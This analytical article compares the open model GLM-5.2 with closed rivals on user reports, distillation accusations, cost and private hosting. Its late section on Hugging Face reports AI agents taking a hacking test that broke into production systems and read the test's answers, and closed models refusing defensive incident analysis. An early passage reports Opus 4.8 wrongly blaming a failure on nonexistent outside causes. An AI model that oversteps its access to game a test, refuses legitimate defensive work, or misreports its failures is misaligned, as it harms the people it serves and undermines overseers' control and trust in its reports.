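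Michał Wadas, who wanted custom error pages on a cluster of servers, gave the most striking favourable report. Opus 4.8 had tried the day before, failed, and attributed the failure to outside causes that did not exist. GLM-5.2 solved the problem in two hours for $7.32. It reproduced the fault, reduced it to the smallest case that still failed, and eventually found a conflict between templates.

Wadas cautioned that GLM-5.2 had looked through the project's history and found Claude's attempt, which Wadas had reversed. According to its output, GLM-5.2 had been planning the same approach and assumed that it had not worked. It therefore had information that Opus 4.8 had lacked. The episode is good evidence that GLM-5.2 can investigate a fault methodically, but it is not a fair comparison of the two models.

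Jeremy Howard, whose praise for GLM-5.2 spread widely, said that it responded with nuance and judgement and handled long contexts very well. A user named Vlad G. had GLM-5.2 and Opus each gather data and build a dashboard. GLM-5.2's was right the first time, while Opus's needed fixing, even though GLM-5.2 cannot process images and so could not check how its dashboard looked. Willison was impressed by its high ranking for web design because he had assumed that a great model for that work would need to accept images.

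The complaints were mostly about other kinds of work:

- QC, who tried it in conversation, found it sloppy and "willing to settle for college essay". In one paragraph of its media analysis, every sentence denied one thing in order to assert another.
- The writer Gwern asked for ideas for a comic. GLM-5.2 produced 20 and picked its five best, and Gwern thought those were mostly garbage, "as usual for GLM outside coding tasks".
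- A user called iceman saw only a mild improvement on GLM-5.1 in role-play and fiction, and still slightly preferred DeepSeek V4 Pro.
- GLM-5.2 scored badly on You're Absolutely Right, a test of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are correct.

Programmers had criticisms too. After several informal side-by-side comparisons with Opus 4.8, the user typebulb concluded that GLM-5.2 was excellent at puzzle-like programming but struggled with real problems, lacked common sense and failed to follow basic instructions. Andy Timm found its abilities more uneven than those of Claude or GPT models. He wrote that this also affected programming, because working through ideas for a feature with a model is a conversation, and GLM-5.2 is weaker at conversation.

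Another user tested models on very long tasks by having them write a JavaScript engine in C and running it against more than 90,000 tests. GLM-5.2 was by far the best open model but 12th overall. Reviews by Opus and GPT-5.5 praised the quality of its code. The user thought its weakness was deciding what to work on as the context grew extremely long, and that supervision or a better harness could make up for much of this. This doesn't necessarily contradict Howard's praise for its handling of long contexts, since few everyday jobs are as long as writing a JavaScript engine.

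Reports like these show what a model can do, but they are poor evidence of how often it does it. Suppose that Opus 4.8 solves half of all hard server problems and GLM-5.2 solves 30%, independently of each other. Of 100 people who try both on one such problem, about 15 will see GLM-5.2 succeed where Opus fails (0.3 × 0.5), and about 35 will see the reverse. If the 15 are the ones who post, because their result is more surprising, readers will repeatedly see the weaker model win.

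People who post because they are excited or annoyed will distort the overall tone, but that doesn't easily explain the divide between programming and everything else. There is no obvious reason for the excited ones to be mostly programmers and the annoyed ones mostly writers, unless the model really is better at programming. Several people also described the same divide independently. It fits how Z.ai trained the model, using thousands of coding tasks that tests can grade automatically, which they can't do for creative work such as a comic.

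### Did Z.ai train GLM-5.2 on Claude's outputs?

Mowshowitz wrote that he would be greatly surprised if Z.ai had not distilled GLM-5.2 heavily from Claude Opus, meaning trained it on text Opus produced. His evidence was that GLM-5.2 often calls itself Claude and has a distinct "Claude voice". One of his readers, who gives models long personality interviews, also compared it to Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because its reasoning was wordy, ornate and full of expressions of doubt. Many users had already mistaken GLM-5 for a Claude model while it was anonymous.

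The name alone is weak evidence. The web contains many transcripts of conversations with Claude, and a model can learn the name from them. Users have reported that Claude sometimes claims to be DeepSeek when asked in Mandarin. A harness built for Claude may also prompt the answer, although Mowshowitz thought this was mostly not the cause. A consistent style is harder to pick up by accident than a name, but web text could account for some of that too.

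In July, Benji Berczi and Kyuhee Kim tested whether models behave more like Claude when told they are Claude. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, they gave this instruction to seven models, including GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Meta's older Llama 3.3, and measured how each one's behaviour changed. If GLM-5.2 had only picked up the name, the instruction should affect it about as much as it affects Llama, whereas heavy training on Claude's outputs could produce a larger shift towards Claude's habits. The test is still indirect evidence of what Z.ai did, because it measures the trained model's behaviour and not the training itself.

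Anthropic's records of who used Claude are more direct evidence. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Z.ai was not among them, and Latent Space called the omission notable when GLM-5.2 came out. Anyone weighing Mowshowitz's claim in June could therefore consider both the model's own behaviour and Z.ai's absence from Anthropic's list.

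In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) stated that Z.ai had collected the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 through 273 fraudulent accounts and used Claude to turn it into clean training data for GLM models. Anthropic attributes to Z.ai more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June, and more than 3.4 million over 17 days in June and July. Z.ai also had Claude judge other models' outputs, filter training data, and write practice tasks with solutions and tests.

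Z.ai's 3.4 million exchanges in 17 days are far fewer than the 151 million that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba and the 23 million it attributes to Moonshot, but the Alibaba and Moonshot figures cover May to July. Z.ai averaged about 200,000 exchanges a day, close to Moonshot's rate of about 250,000 if Moonshot was active for all three months.

The dates make this activity hard to connect to GLM-5.2. Z.ai released the model in mid-June, and much of what Anthropic counted probably came too late to train it. That data could have gone into GLM-5.3, which came out in August. But the figures cover only the periods in which Anthropic observed the traffic, and Z.ai may have started earlier.

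Three US agencies published a similar accusation in the same month. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) lists Z.ai among six Chinese companies that distilled American models. According to CyberInsider, the advisory says that by mid-2026 Z.ai had collected billions of tokens of output from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. If so, Claude was not its only source. Here too, it is unclear whether the data came in time for GLM-5.2.

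Neither accuser is neutral. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and campaigns for export controls on chips, and it gives totals without the underlying records. Z.ai's account of GLM-5.2 describes distillation from expert models that the company had trained itself. Still, Anthropic's figures are specific and match what users noticed in the model. Z.ai very probably trained on Claude's outputs by the summer of 2026, and GLM-5.2 probably benefited, but how much is unknown.

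### Does distillation make a model generalise worse?

Mowshowitz wrote that distilled models tend to generalise poorly, doing better on benchmarks and common tasks than on unusual ones, and that distillation makes people underestimate the gap in capabilities.

The first has a plausible mechanism. A lab that trains a model on another model's answers gets examples only for the questions it thought to ask, which will include many common programming tasks and few unusual ones. The new model is also trained mostly on successful work, so it gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

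If that is right, the measured gap between an original model and a copy depends on the mix of tasks in the test. For example, the original might succeed on 84% of common tasks and 70% of unusual ones, and the copy on 80% and 40%. On a benchmark in which 95% of the tasks are common, the original would score 83% and the copy 78%, a gap of 5 points. For a customer whose work is 40% unusual tasks, the original would succeed 78% of the time and the copy 64%, a gap of 14 points.

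GLM-5.2 shows signs of this, including typebulb's complaint about real programming and the low PortBench score. But the same signs would appear if Z.ai had never trained on Claude's outputs and had concentrated its reinforcement learning on tasks that resemble benchmarks. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to train two copies of one base model in the same way, except that only one learned from Claude's outputs.

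Anthropic's own experiments are evidence against Mowshowitz's view. Anthropic reports that a distilled model's gains can spread beyond the tasks and subjects the copying lab targeted, because the model picks up general reasoning that helps with nearly everything. In its research, distillation helped models with dangerous work in biology and hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about either. But Anthropic has an interest in stressing how much distillers gain, and its report gives no scores. The gains could also spread to new subjects but do so less well than the original model's abilities.

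CAISI's hacking tests provide some independent evidence on whether GLM-5.2 is strong only where Z.ai advertised scores, since Z.ai published none for this kind of work. CAISI judged the model's overall abilities to be similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking abilities to be similar to those of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. By this measure, it was slightly less far behind in hacking than in general, when it should have been further behind if its strength were limited to the advertised areas. However, hacking draws on programming skill, so it is more familiar to a coding model than fiction would be.

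The improvement on DeepSWE, whose tasks were new, is also evidence against a severe problem with generalisation. The evidence supports concluding that GLM-5.2 was weaker outside its specialities than its best scores suggested, but it doesn't establish that distillation was the cause.

How much of the model's strength came from Claude is a separate question. The three agencies describe distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution disagreed in testimony to a US House committee. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) argues that distillation can improve a model only so far and does not fully explain the Chinese labs' progress, because they also publish real innovations that American researchers recognise. GLM-5.2's IndexShare is a good example, since Claude's outputs contain answers and reasoning but don't show how a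 model searches its context, so they could not have supplied it.

Z.ai used Claude to write and grade practice tasks. A model that attempts those tasks learns from its own successes and failures, even if Claude wrote the questions. Copied examples may have served mainly as a starting point, teaching the model enough for some of its attempts to succeed. The more of the training that worked this way, the less reason there is to expect the weaknesses of a model trained only on copied examples.

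Mowshowitz's second conclusion depends less on how well GLM-5.2 generalises. A lab that relies on a rival's model can look only a few months behind and still be unable to make the next advance alone. He thought this mattered more now that the top models might be unavailable for distillation. The US had restricted Fable 5 ten days before he wrote.

That expectation was partly right. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of Fable's safeguards, and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American lab's model. But the restriction on Fable 5 ended on 30 June, and the NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot extracted a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Citing Reuters, Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that by late November Moonshot was distilling Google's and Meta's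 models because OpenAI and Anthropic had shut it out. Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, was running late at the same time. A shortage of Claude data could have caused that delay, but so could many other things.

One commenter on Mowshowitz's post worried that a model that learned from Claude may also have learned its blind spots, which would make GLM-5.2 a poor choice for checking Claude's work. Wadas's server problem is slight evidence both for and against this. GLM-5.2 had been planning the same failed approach as Claude, but it found the right one once it saw that the first had not worked.

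### Where Mowshowitz and Lambert disagree

The two largely agreed on the facts. Both ranked GLM-5.2 first among open models and dated its abilities to roughly the winter of 2025–26, and neither thought it matched the best closed models.

Lambert and Mowshowitz disagreed about which comparison matters. Lambert's threshold is fixed at the level of Opus 4.5, so an open model that reaches it has crossed it however far closed models advance. Mowshowitz compared GLM-5.2 with the other models people could choose in June 2026. By that standard, people need another reason to use a model that is only as good as the best of the previous winter. Given the price, he found it hard to name one for people who don't value openness in itself.

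Mowshowitz addressed the idea of a threshold when he replied to a reader, Vlad Ciobanu, who had written that GLM-5.2 was now useful and reliable enough for real work in companies. Mowshowitz called this inevitable if the tasks stay mostly the same, because open models keep improving and will eventually be good enough for more and more of them. He wrote that this doesn't hold "if the tasks and standards change". A programmer who was delighted with Opus 4.5 in January might give an agent harder jobs by June and find that a model as good as Opus 4.5 fails at them.

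Both descriptions can be true, but of different people. A company that needs the same kind of report every week has a fixed standard that GLM-5.2 either meets or doesn't, while someone who keeps handing over larger projects has a standard that keeps rising. Lambert puts himself in the second group by saying he would always pay more for the best agent, but his verdict on GLM-5.2 is mostly about the first group.

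They also relied on different evidence. Lambert had tried the model himself, while Mowshowitz reported no extended trial of his own and relied on scores and other people's accounts, most of which concern the model in isolation. Graham Neubig, who had a comparison of agents circulating that week, argued that tests should rate a model and its harness together. According to Latent Space's summary, which model came out ahead in that comparison depended on the model family and the cost. Lambert's approach is therefore more useful for choosing a tool, since people use the model and harness together. But a trial in one harness isn't enough to rank a model against the frontier, and Mowshowitz had broader evidence for that. He concluded that GLM-5.2 was the right pick for hard problems "if you need your model to be open".

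## What does it cost to run, and when is it the right choice?

Companies charge for language models by the token, but customers care about the cost of a finished task, which also depends on how many tokens the model uses. SemiAnalysis reported in April that OpenAI charged twice as much per token for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-5.4, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its tests cost only about 20% more to run because the newer model used about 40% fewer tokens. Z.ai kept GLM-5.1's prices for GLM-5.2, but the average cost of a task nearly doubled.

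### From the price of a token to the price of a task

Since an agent works from the whole conversation at every step, the provider can store its calculations on the earlier part and charge less for that part the next time. Providers call this cached input. These were the prices per million tokens in June 2026, including the closed models' cached prices as collected by shayanspiel, in *Is GLM-5.2 cheaper than the frontier?*:

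| Type of token | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.40 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Cached input | $0.26 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Output | $4.40 | $25.00 | $30.00 |

Artificial Analysis put the cost of running GLM-5.2 on its index at about $0.46 per task. The model generates roughly 43,000 output tokens per task, which cost $0.19 at $4.40 per million. The other $0.27, almost 60% of the total, is for input tokens. In a task with many steps, most of the input is context the model already processed at an earlier step.

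Suppose that an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, and that each step adds 2,000 tokens of replies and tool results. Over n steps it reads

10,000n + 2,000 × n(n − 1)/2 tokens.

With 25 steps, this comes to 850,000 tokens, of which only 58,000 are new. At Z.ai's prices, reading them costs $0.29, close to the real average of $0.27. Without the cached price, it would cost $1.19.

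Because the second term grows with the square of the number of steps, long tasks cost far more than short ones. They also reduce GLM-5.2's price advantage. Its output costs 5.7 times less than Opus 4.8's, but its cached input costs only 1.9 times less, and cached input makes up more of the bill as a task goes on. If both models write 1,720 tokens per step and the provider charges nothing to store the cache, the totals are:

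| Steps | Tokens read | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8's bill compared with GLM-5.2's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.85 million | $0.48 | $1.76 | 3.7 times |
| 50 | 2.95 million | $1.27 | $4.11 | 3.2 times |
| 200 | 41.8 million | $12.85 | $31.34 | 2.4 times |

GLM-5.2's percentage discount is smallest on the long tasks Z.ai designed it for, though the saving in dollars is largest there. The newsletter writer robonomics, who compares models' running costs, points out in *Open Source Models* that list prices can mislead when an agent reads mostly from the cache.

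Artificial Analysis (2026) had introduced cost per task the day before it published GLM-5.2's results. It adds up what a model spends on the whole index and divides by the number of tasks. The table below combines its June figures with token counts for the closed models that a user named Tiberium copied from its site into a Hacker News discussion, *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model on Artificial Analysis*, opened by himata4113:

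| Model | Index score | Output tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 33,000 | $3.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 56 | 41,000 | $1.78 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 55 | 16,000 | $0.99 |
| GLM-5.2 (Max) | 51 | 43,000 | $0.46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (max) | 44 | 37,000 | $0.05 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 44 | 24,000 | $0.18 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43 | 35,000 | $0.31 |
| GLM-5.1 | 40 | 26,000 | $0.25 |

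GLM-5.2 cost about a quarter as much per task as Opus 4.8, the saving that *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* advertises. It cost nearly half as much as GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5's output tokens are almost seven times as expensive. DeepSeek V4 Pro generated nearly as many tokens as GLM-5.2 but cost about a ninth as much because its prices are lower.

The cost of output rose from about $0.11 per task with GLM-5.1 to $0.19 with GLM-5.2, and the cost of reading rose from about $0.14 to $0.27. GLM-5.2 therefore seems to have reasoned for longer and also either taken more steps or carried more text from one step to the next.

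Because the weights are public, a customer can also look for a cheaper host. Willison noted on 17 June that almost all of the nine companies offering the model on OpenRouter charged the same as Z.ai. But a commenter in the Hacker News discussion had found a small host, Crof, that charged $0.50 for new input, $0.08 for cached input and $2.20 for output. At those prices the average task would cost less than $0.20. But Crof served a compressed version of the model. Another commenter warned that some hosts set models up badly or compress them without saying so.

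Subscriptions are harder to compare, because the customer pays for a monthly allowance. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists Z.ai's plans at $12.60 to $112 a month, while Mowshowitz lists them at $10 to $160 with a discount for paying yearly. The two top prices would agree if the yearly discount were 30%. Lambert had predicted an explosion in usage at $5 a month, but even the cheapest plan cost at least twice that. Heavy users of Claude or GPT models may already have a subscription, in which case paying Z.ai for each token would save them nothing.

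### Were Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 cheaper?

Artificial Analysis wrote that GLM-5.2 had the lowest cost per task of any model at its level. It placed the model on the Pareto frontier, meaning no model in the comparison was both cheaper and at least as good. Four days later, the developer Theo Browne praised GLM-5.2 on X but said it was "not cheap", because Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were cheaper and smarter at medium effort.

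Artificial Analysis and Browne cannot both be right about the same set of models. If GPT-5.5 at medium was cheaper and better than GLM-5.2, then GLM-5.2 was not on a frontier that included GPT-5.5 at medium. Artificial Analysis ran GLM-5.2 at Max, and the closed models' costs in its June articles are also for their highest settings. Browne kept GLM-5.2 at Max but ran the other two models at lower settings.

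Those articles don't include June costs for the medium settings, but we can estimate the cost for GPT-5.5. In April, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5 at medium matched Opus 4.7 at max for a quarter of the cost. If Opus 4.7 cost about as much per task as Opus 4.8 did in June, GPT-5.5 at medium would cost about $0.45 per task, almost the same as GLM-5.2's $0.46. The estimate is rough because Artificial Analysis changed several of its tests between April and June.

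There is better support for Browne's claim that GPT-5.5 is smarter. Another commenter posted a list of scores from Artificial Analysis' coding index, where GPT-5.5 scored 56.2 at medium effort and 52.1 at low, while GLM-5.2 scored 50.7 at Max. For the claim about cost to hold, turning the effort down would have to cut Opus 4.8's bill by 74% to match GLM-5.2's, compared with 54% for GPT-5.5.

shayanspiel's rebuttal of Browne doesn't settle the matter. It gives every model the same number of tokens and finds Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 five to six times as expensive. But Browne's argument was that at medium effort they need far fewer tokens, so a calculation that holds the number equal leaves out the thing in dispute. It also refers to GLM-5.2 at medium effort, a setting the model does not have.

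A fairer comparison would lower GLM-5.2's effort setting too. The Executive Brief's *GLM-5.2 crushes GPT-5.5 on long-horizon coding, costs 1/6th on API* reports nearly 85,000 output tokens per task at Max, and about half as many at High, where it scores a few points lower. (The total is higher than Artificial Analysis' 43,000, presumably because it comes from harder coding tasks.) If High halves only the output tokens, the average cost per task falls from $0.46 to about $0.37. If it also halves the input tokens, the cost falls to $0.23. A buyer in June could therefore have chosen GPT-5.5 at medium for about $0.45 per task, or a somewhat weaker GLM-5.2 at High for less.

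One user, ponyous, compared lower reasoning settings directly by having models write code for three-dimensional objects. ponyous scored 63 results from GLM-5.2, some with reasoning at High and some with it off. At High, each object cost $0.18, the same as with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash at low effort. GLM-5.2 took 289 seconds, compared with 68 for Gemini, and its objects were 6% worse. GLM-5.2 could not check how the objects looked, so this may be an unusually bad task for it.

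In July, OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 family turned the argument clearly in Browne's favour. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it set a new frontier for score against cost. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol vs GLM-5.2* gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 51 at low effort, for $0.18 per task, and GLM-5.2 a score of 53 at Max, for $0.44. Both scores come from a slightly revised index, so they are not exactly comparable with the June ones. The closed model nearly matched GLM-5.2 for about 40% of the cost, even though its tokens cost over three times as much on average.

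Browne also complained about the wait. GLM-5.2 would take about seven and a half minutes to write 43,000 tokens at the 95 tokens a second that Mowshowitz cites. Artificial Analysis measured 3.7 minutes per task for GPT-5.5 and 6.4 for Opus 4.8. When Tiberium asked for a mathematics library of 400 to 600 lines, GLM-5.2 reasoned for more than 15 minutes before writing the first file.

Extra waiting time matters less for an overnight job than for someone at a keyboard. If a programmer's time costs $60 an hour, 79 seconds of extra waiting cancels the $1.32 saved by using GLM-5.2 instead of Opus 4.8. The user typebulb told Mowshowitz that GLM-5.2 cost more than Opus 4.8 once time was included.

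### Too dear for easy work, too weak for hard work

Mowshowitz thought there might well be no model both cheaper and better than GLM-5.2, but that it would still be hard to find a use for. Other open models were much cheaper and often good enough for easy tasks in bulk, and people usually want the best model they can get for the hardest tasks. That left the tasks in between, and he asked how anyone would know in advance which tasks those were.

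His argument is strongest for a company that can test results automatically. It can give every task to DeepSeek V4 Pro for $0.05, and pass the failures to Opus 4.8 for $1.78. Replacing DeepSeek with GLM-5.2 adds $0.41 to every task and saves $1.78 whenever GLM-5.2 succeeds where DeepSeek would have failed. It pays only if GLM-5.2's success rate is higher by at least

0.41 / 1.78 ≈ 23 percentage points.

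CAISI found the two models about equal on PortBench, its unpublished coding test. In the Hacker News discussion, one user spent $5 on GLM-5.2 in half an hour of fairly slow work and found it at least four times as expensive as DeepSeek V4 but not much better. Another thought DeepSeek was good enough for 95% of coding tasks.

But by the same calculation, GLM-5.2 may be useful for a second attempt. Once DeepSeek has failed, the company can try GLM-5.2 for $0.46 before paying for Opus 4.8. This saves money if GLM-5.2 solves more than 26% of the tasks DeepSeek failed (0.46/1.78), or more than 46% if the last model is GPT-5.5. The company doesn't have to recognise medium-hard tasks beforehand, because it can identify them from the failed tests. The calculation assumes that the tests are reliable and that a failed attempt costs nothing beyond the tokens.

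When a person has to check the work, failures cost more. If each attempt costs c in tokens and r in checking, and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is

(c + r) / p.

On DeepSWE, GLM-5.2 solved 44% of tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 59%. At those rates and the costs per task above, Opus 4.8 becomes cheaper once checking an attempt costs more than $3.41, or about three and a half minutes of work at $60 an hour. The exact figure is unreliable because the costs and success rates come from different tests and a second attempt at a failed task is less likely to succeed than a first, but the cost of checking can still quickly outweigh the cost of tokens. robonomics, who found that GLM often needed the most retries for the same task, also recommends comparing the full cost of a successful result.

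After using GLM-5.2 for a couple of weeks, Alderson found it hard to tell apart from Opus and GPT, and *GLM 5.2 and the coming AI margin collapse (part 1)* calls it the first open-weight model to genuinely compete with them. For users with the same experience, a quarter of the price is reason enough to choose it. By August, however, Z.ai had a better option in GLM-5.3. On Z.ai's private coding test, GLM-5.3 at High solved 31.4% of tasks with about 50,000 output tokens each, while GLM-5.2 at Max solved 23.4% with 96,000, according to SemiAnalysis.

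Mowshowitz allowed one clear exception to his argument, for people with hard problems who need an open model. He didn't say in his June post who those people are, or give advice about running agents locally or privately. People usually need an open model because they cannot send their data to an outside company, or because they cannot risk losing access to the model they use, which had just happened to Fable 5's users.

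### What it takes to run it privately

The released files store each of the 753 billion parameters in 16 bits, or two bytes, for a total of 1.51 terabytes. Quantisation reduces this by storing the parameters less precisely. At eight bits per parameter, the model needs half as much memory, and at four bits a quarter, although real files are somewhat larger because their makers keep the most sensitive parts at higher precision.

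| Precision | Minimum size of weights | Hardware | Tokens written per second | Time to write 43,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1,510 GB | 19 H100 chips | – | – |
| 8-bit | 750 GB | 8 H200 chips | – | – |
| 4-bit | 380 GB | 6 RTX Pro 6000 cards | 30.5 | 23 minutes |
| 3-bit | 280 GB | 1 RTX 5090 card and 384 GB of ordinary memory | 4.2 | 2.8 hours |
| 1-bit | 95 GB | Mac Studio with 256 GB | 21.6 | 33 minutes |

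Herm-an calculated the first row in *Open Weights, Closed Wallet* from the 80 GB of memory on each H100. The second row is the default in *GLM-5.2*, a set-up guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for serving models. NVIDIA also recommends eight H200s, or 16 for a faster set-up in which some chips read the input and others write the output. These are data-centre machines that can serve many people at once.

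The other rows are for single users. Mowshowitz quotes the 4-bit result from a user, Leyten. The 3-bit result is from SlavikF's *Performance report UD-Q3_K_XL on RTX 5090 + 384GB DDR5*. The Mac result is from a post by Unsloth, which makes the compressed files. Herm-an had expected only 3 to 9 tokens a second from such a Mac, which costs about $9,500. The 1-bit file is much bigger than 95 GB. Herm-an gives 176 GB, though that figure is for the older GLM-5, which is nearly the same size as GLM-5.2.

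Agents read much more than they write, so writing speed understates the delay. SlavikF's computer took 85 seconds to read a prompt of 1,312 tokens. At that rate, it would need 54 minutes to read 50,000 tokens of code before it started writing. If it stores its earlier calculations, it only has to read that code once per conversation, but every new file adds to the wait. In another Hacker News discussion, *GLM-5.2 – How to Run Locally*, a user called zkmon wrote that keeping most of a model outside the graphics card's memory never works well, and that they had tried it many times and deleted the files.

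Compression may also make the model worse. To show that the 1-bit version can perform well, Unsloth cites one successful comparison with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but a single prompt can't show how often the model makes mistakes over a hundred steps. The evidence for milder compression is stronger. Phala, a hosting company, reduced only the expert blocks to four bits, since they hold most of the parameters, and reported that quality stayed close to the original's.

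Long conversations take more memory because the system stores data about each token. The GPU-rental company Spheron advises storing this data in eight bits to fit a million tokens on eight H200s, and vLLM's default command does so. A commenter in himata4113's discussion warned against this, saying that eight-bit conversation data can noticeably reduce quality, while eight-bit weights lose almost nothing. Anyone who needs both the long context and full precision has to buy or rent more chips.

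Running a server saves money only if it stays busy. If eight H200s rent for $3 an hour each, the server costs $24 an hour, which would pay for 52 average tasks at Z.ai's prices. If each task takes seven and a half minutes, the server has to work on six or seven at once, day and night, to break even. A large engineering department might keep it that busy, but a single programmer would not.

Privacy depends on who controls the machine. A customer who uses GLM-5.2 through Z.ai or another host sends that host every prompt and file and has to trust its promises about storing them, which gives up the privacy people may expect from an open model. On a rented server, the customer runs the software, and the machine's owner doesn't receive the prompts as part of the service. Herm-an objects that the data still passes through someone else's data centre. The owner could in principle read the machine's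 memory, and a court could order the owner to hand over the disk. Only a company that owns the hardware avoids both risks.

Users can also easily mistake a remote model for a local one. Ollama, a program many people use to run models on their own computers, lists GLM-5.2, but Thunder Compute's *How to Run GLM-5.2 Locally with Unsloth* explains that the only version available there runs on Ollama's servers. The command looks like the ones for local models, but it sends the user's files to those servers.

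Most of this matters less to someone who mainly fears losing access. If a government or developer withdraws a closed model, its users have to switch to another model, but users of GLM-5.2 can move the same weights to a new host, and can rent in the meantime.

### Hugging Face's break-in

The clearest case for GLM-5.2 came from Hugging Face, whose website distributes most open models, including GLM-5.2. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a break-in that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from start to finish.

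The intruder uploaded a dataset that exploited two weaknesses in Hugging Face's dataset-processing software. This let it run its own code on one of the company's machines. It then gained control of the wider system, collected passwords and access keys, and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. It reached some internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that it had altered any public models.

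Hugging Face did not yet know that the agents were OpenAI's. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that a combination of its models was responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The models were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, and according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, they broke into Hugging Face's production database and read the test's answers.

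Hugging Face's security staff had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions to establish the order of events, find out which keys the intruder had accessed, and separate real damage from decoys. They used AI agents for this, trying leading closed models first. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers.

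A later report from Hugging Face named the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Fortune quotes the report as saying they had "refused a large part of that work". noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds that the safeguards treated taking an exploit apart the same way as launching one.

The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own infrastructure. It helped them reconstruct the timeline, decode the malicious code and list the exposed keys. They finished in hours what they said would usually take days, and the attack data and keys never left the company's systems. According to noze, they used NVIDIA's 4-bit version, so they did not need the full 1.51 terabytes.

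Hugging Face chose GLM-5.2 because it was good enough at the analysis, was available at once and didn't refuse the work. Attackers can use an open model for the same reasons. Price had almost nothing to do with Hugging Face's choice. If each logged action took 500 tokens, reading the whole log once would cost about $12 at Z.ai's rates, and a company in the middle of a break-in would have paid Anthropic several times that. Hugging Face also didn't choose GLM-5.2 for being better than Opus or Fable at the analysis, since the refusals prevented any real comparison.

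Hugging Face makes money from open models, so it has an interest in telling this story, and it published no measure of how accurate the analysis was. But its account of the refusals is specific, and it said it was not arguing against safeguards on closed models. A provider could solve part of the problem by giving verified security teams a less restricted model, though they would still have to send their stolen keys to an outside company.

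Hugging Face advises other companies to prepare for an incident by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. That is easier for Hugging Face, which has plenty of suitable chips, than for a small firm. In the comments on the post, one reader asked whether a company with little hardware could manage with a 27-billion-parameter model. Another replied that four Sparks, NVIDIA's small desktop AI computers, would run GLM-5.2 with more than enough context for this kind of investigation.

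## Did the use of open agents grow as Lambert expected?

Use of open models grew enormously between June and December 2026, but GLM-5.2 accounts for only a small part of the measured growth. Lambert had predicted, without giving numbers, an "explosion in usage" and serious price pressure on the closed labs once an open model matched Claude Opus 4.5 as an agent. He also wrote in Interconnects in June that the effects would take a long time to spread through the broader economy, so an early surge would most likely appear among programmers.

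### OpenRouter before and after June

OpenRouter, the marketplace where Willison found nine hosts for GLM-5.2, publishes how many tokens each model handles. Early in 2026, GLM-5 handled 881 billion a week, according to Aigazine. That put it third, behind MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5. By the summer Z.ai's traffic had reached about 570 billion tokens a day, led by GLM-5.2, as Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, reports for the research firm Sacra. The weekly figures below follow from those two sources and from Asplund's estimate that OpenRouter's total volume nearly tripled after March:

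| | Early 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's tokens per week | 0.9 trillion | 4.0 trillion |
| All tokens on OpenRouter per week | about 20 trillion | about 58 trillion |
| Z.ai's share | about 4% | about 7% |

Z.ai's traffic grew about 4.5 times, faster than the marketplace as a whole, but GLM-5.2 also uses more tokens per task. On Artificial Analysis' index, its output and the cost of its input both rose steeply from GLM-5.1, which implies nearly twice as many tokens per task. If GLM-5 used about as many tokens per task as GLM-5.1, the number of tasks grew roughly 2.4 times in half a year, which is strong but not exceptional for this market.

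People were still using GLM-5.2 heavily after Claude Fable 5 came back. It did not fall out of use within a month, which Latent Space's editors had often seen happen to open models.

Chinese open models as a group grew much faster. Asplund reports that their volume rose sevenfold between March and August and passed half of all OpenRouter usage. He describes their share in March as "a small fraction", which seems too low, because in Aigazine's early count the Chinese models in the top ten alone handled 5.3 trillion tokens a week, more than a quarter of the whole marketplace. Their share had started rising well before GLM-5.2, from about 2% in mid-2025.

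Most of the later growth went to companies other than Z.ai. DeepSeek handled 3 trillion tokens a day, mainly with V4 Flash; Tencent handled 1.8 trillion with Hy3; and Xiaomi handled about 760 billion with MiMo. Z.ai came fourth among the Chinese labs and supplied about 8% of OpenRouter's total growth. Asplund attributes the growth to developers moving easier tasks from expensive closed models to cheap open ones. Lambert had instead expected growth because he thought an open model could now do the harder work of a general agent.

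### What OpenRouter leaves out

OpenRouter handles only 1–2% of the world's language-model tokens and attracts people who already favour open models, according to TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026). Its customers can also switch models easily. A company with a yearly contract for Claude will respond to a cheaper rival much more slowly, if at all.

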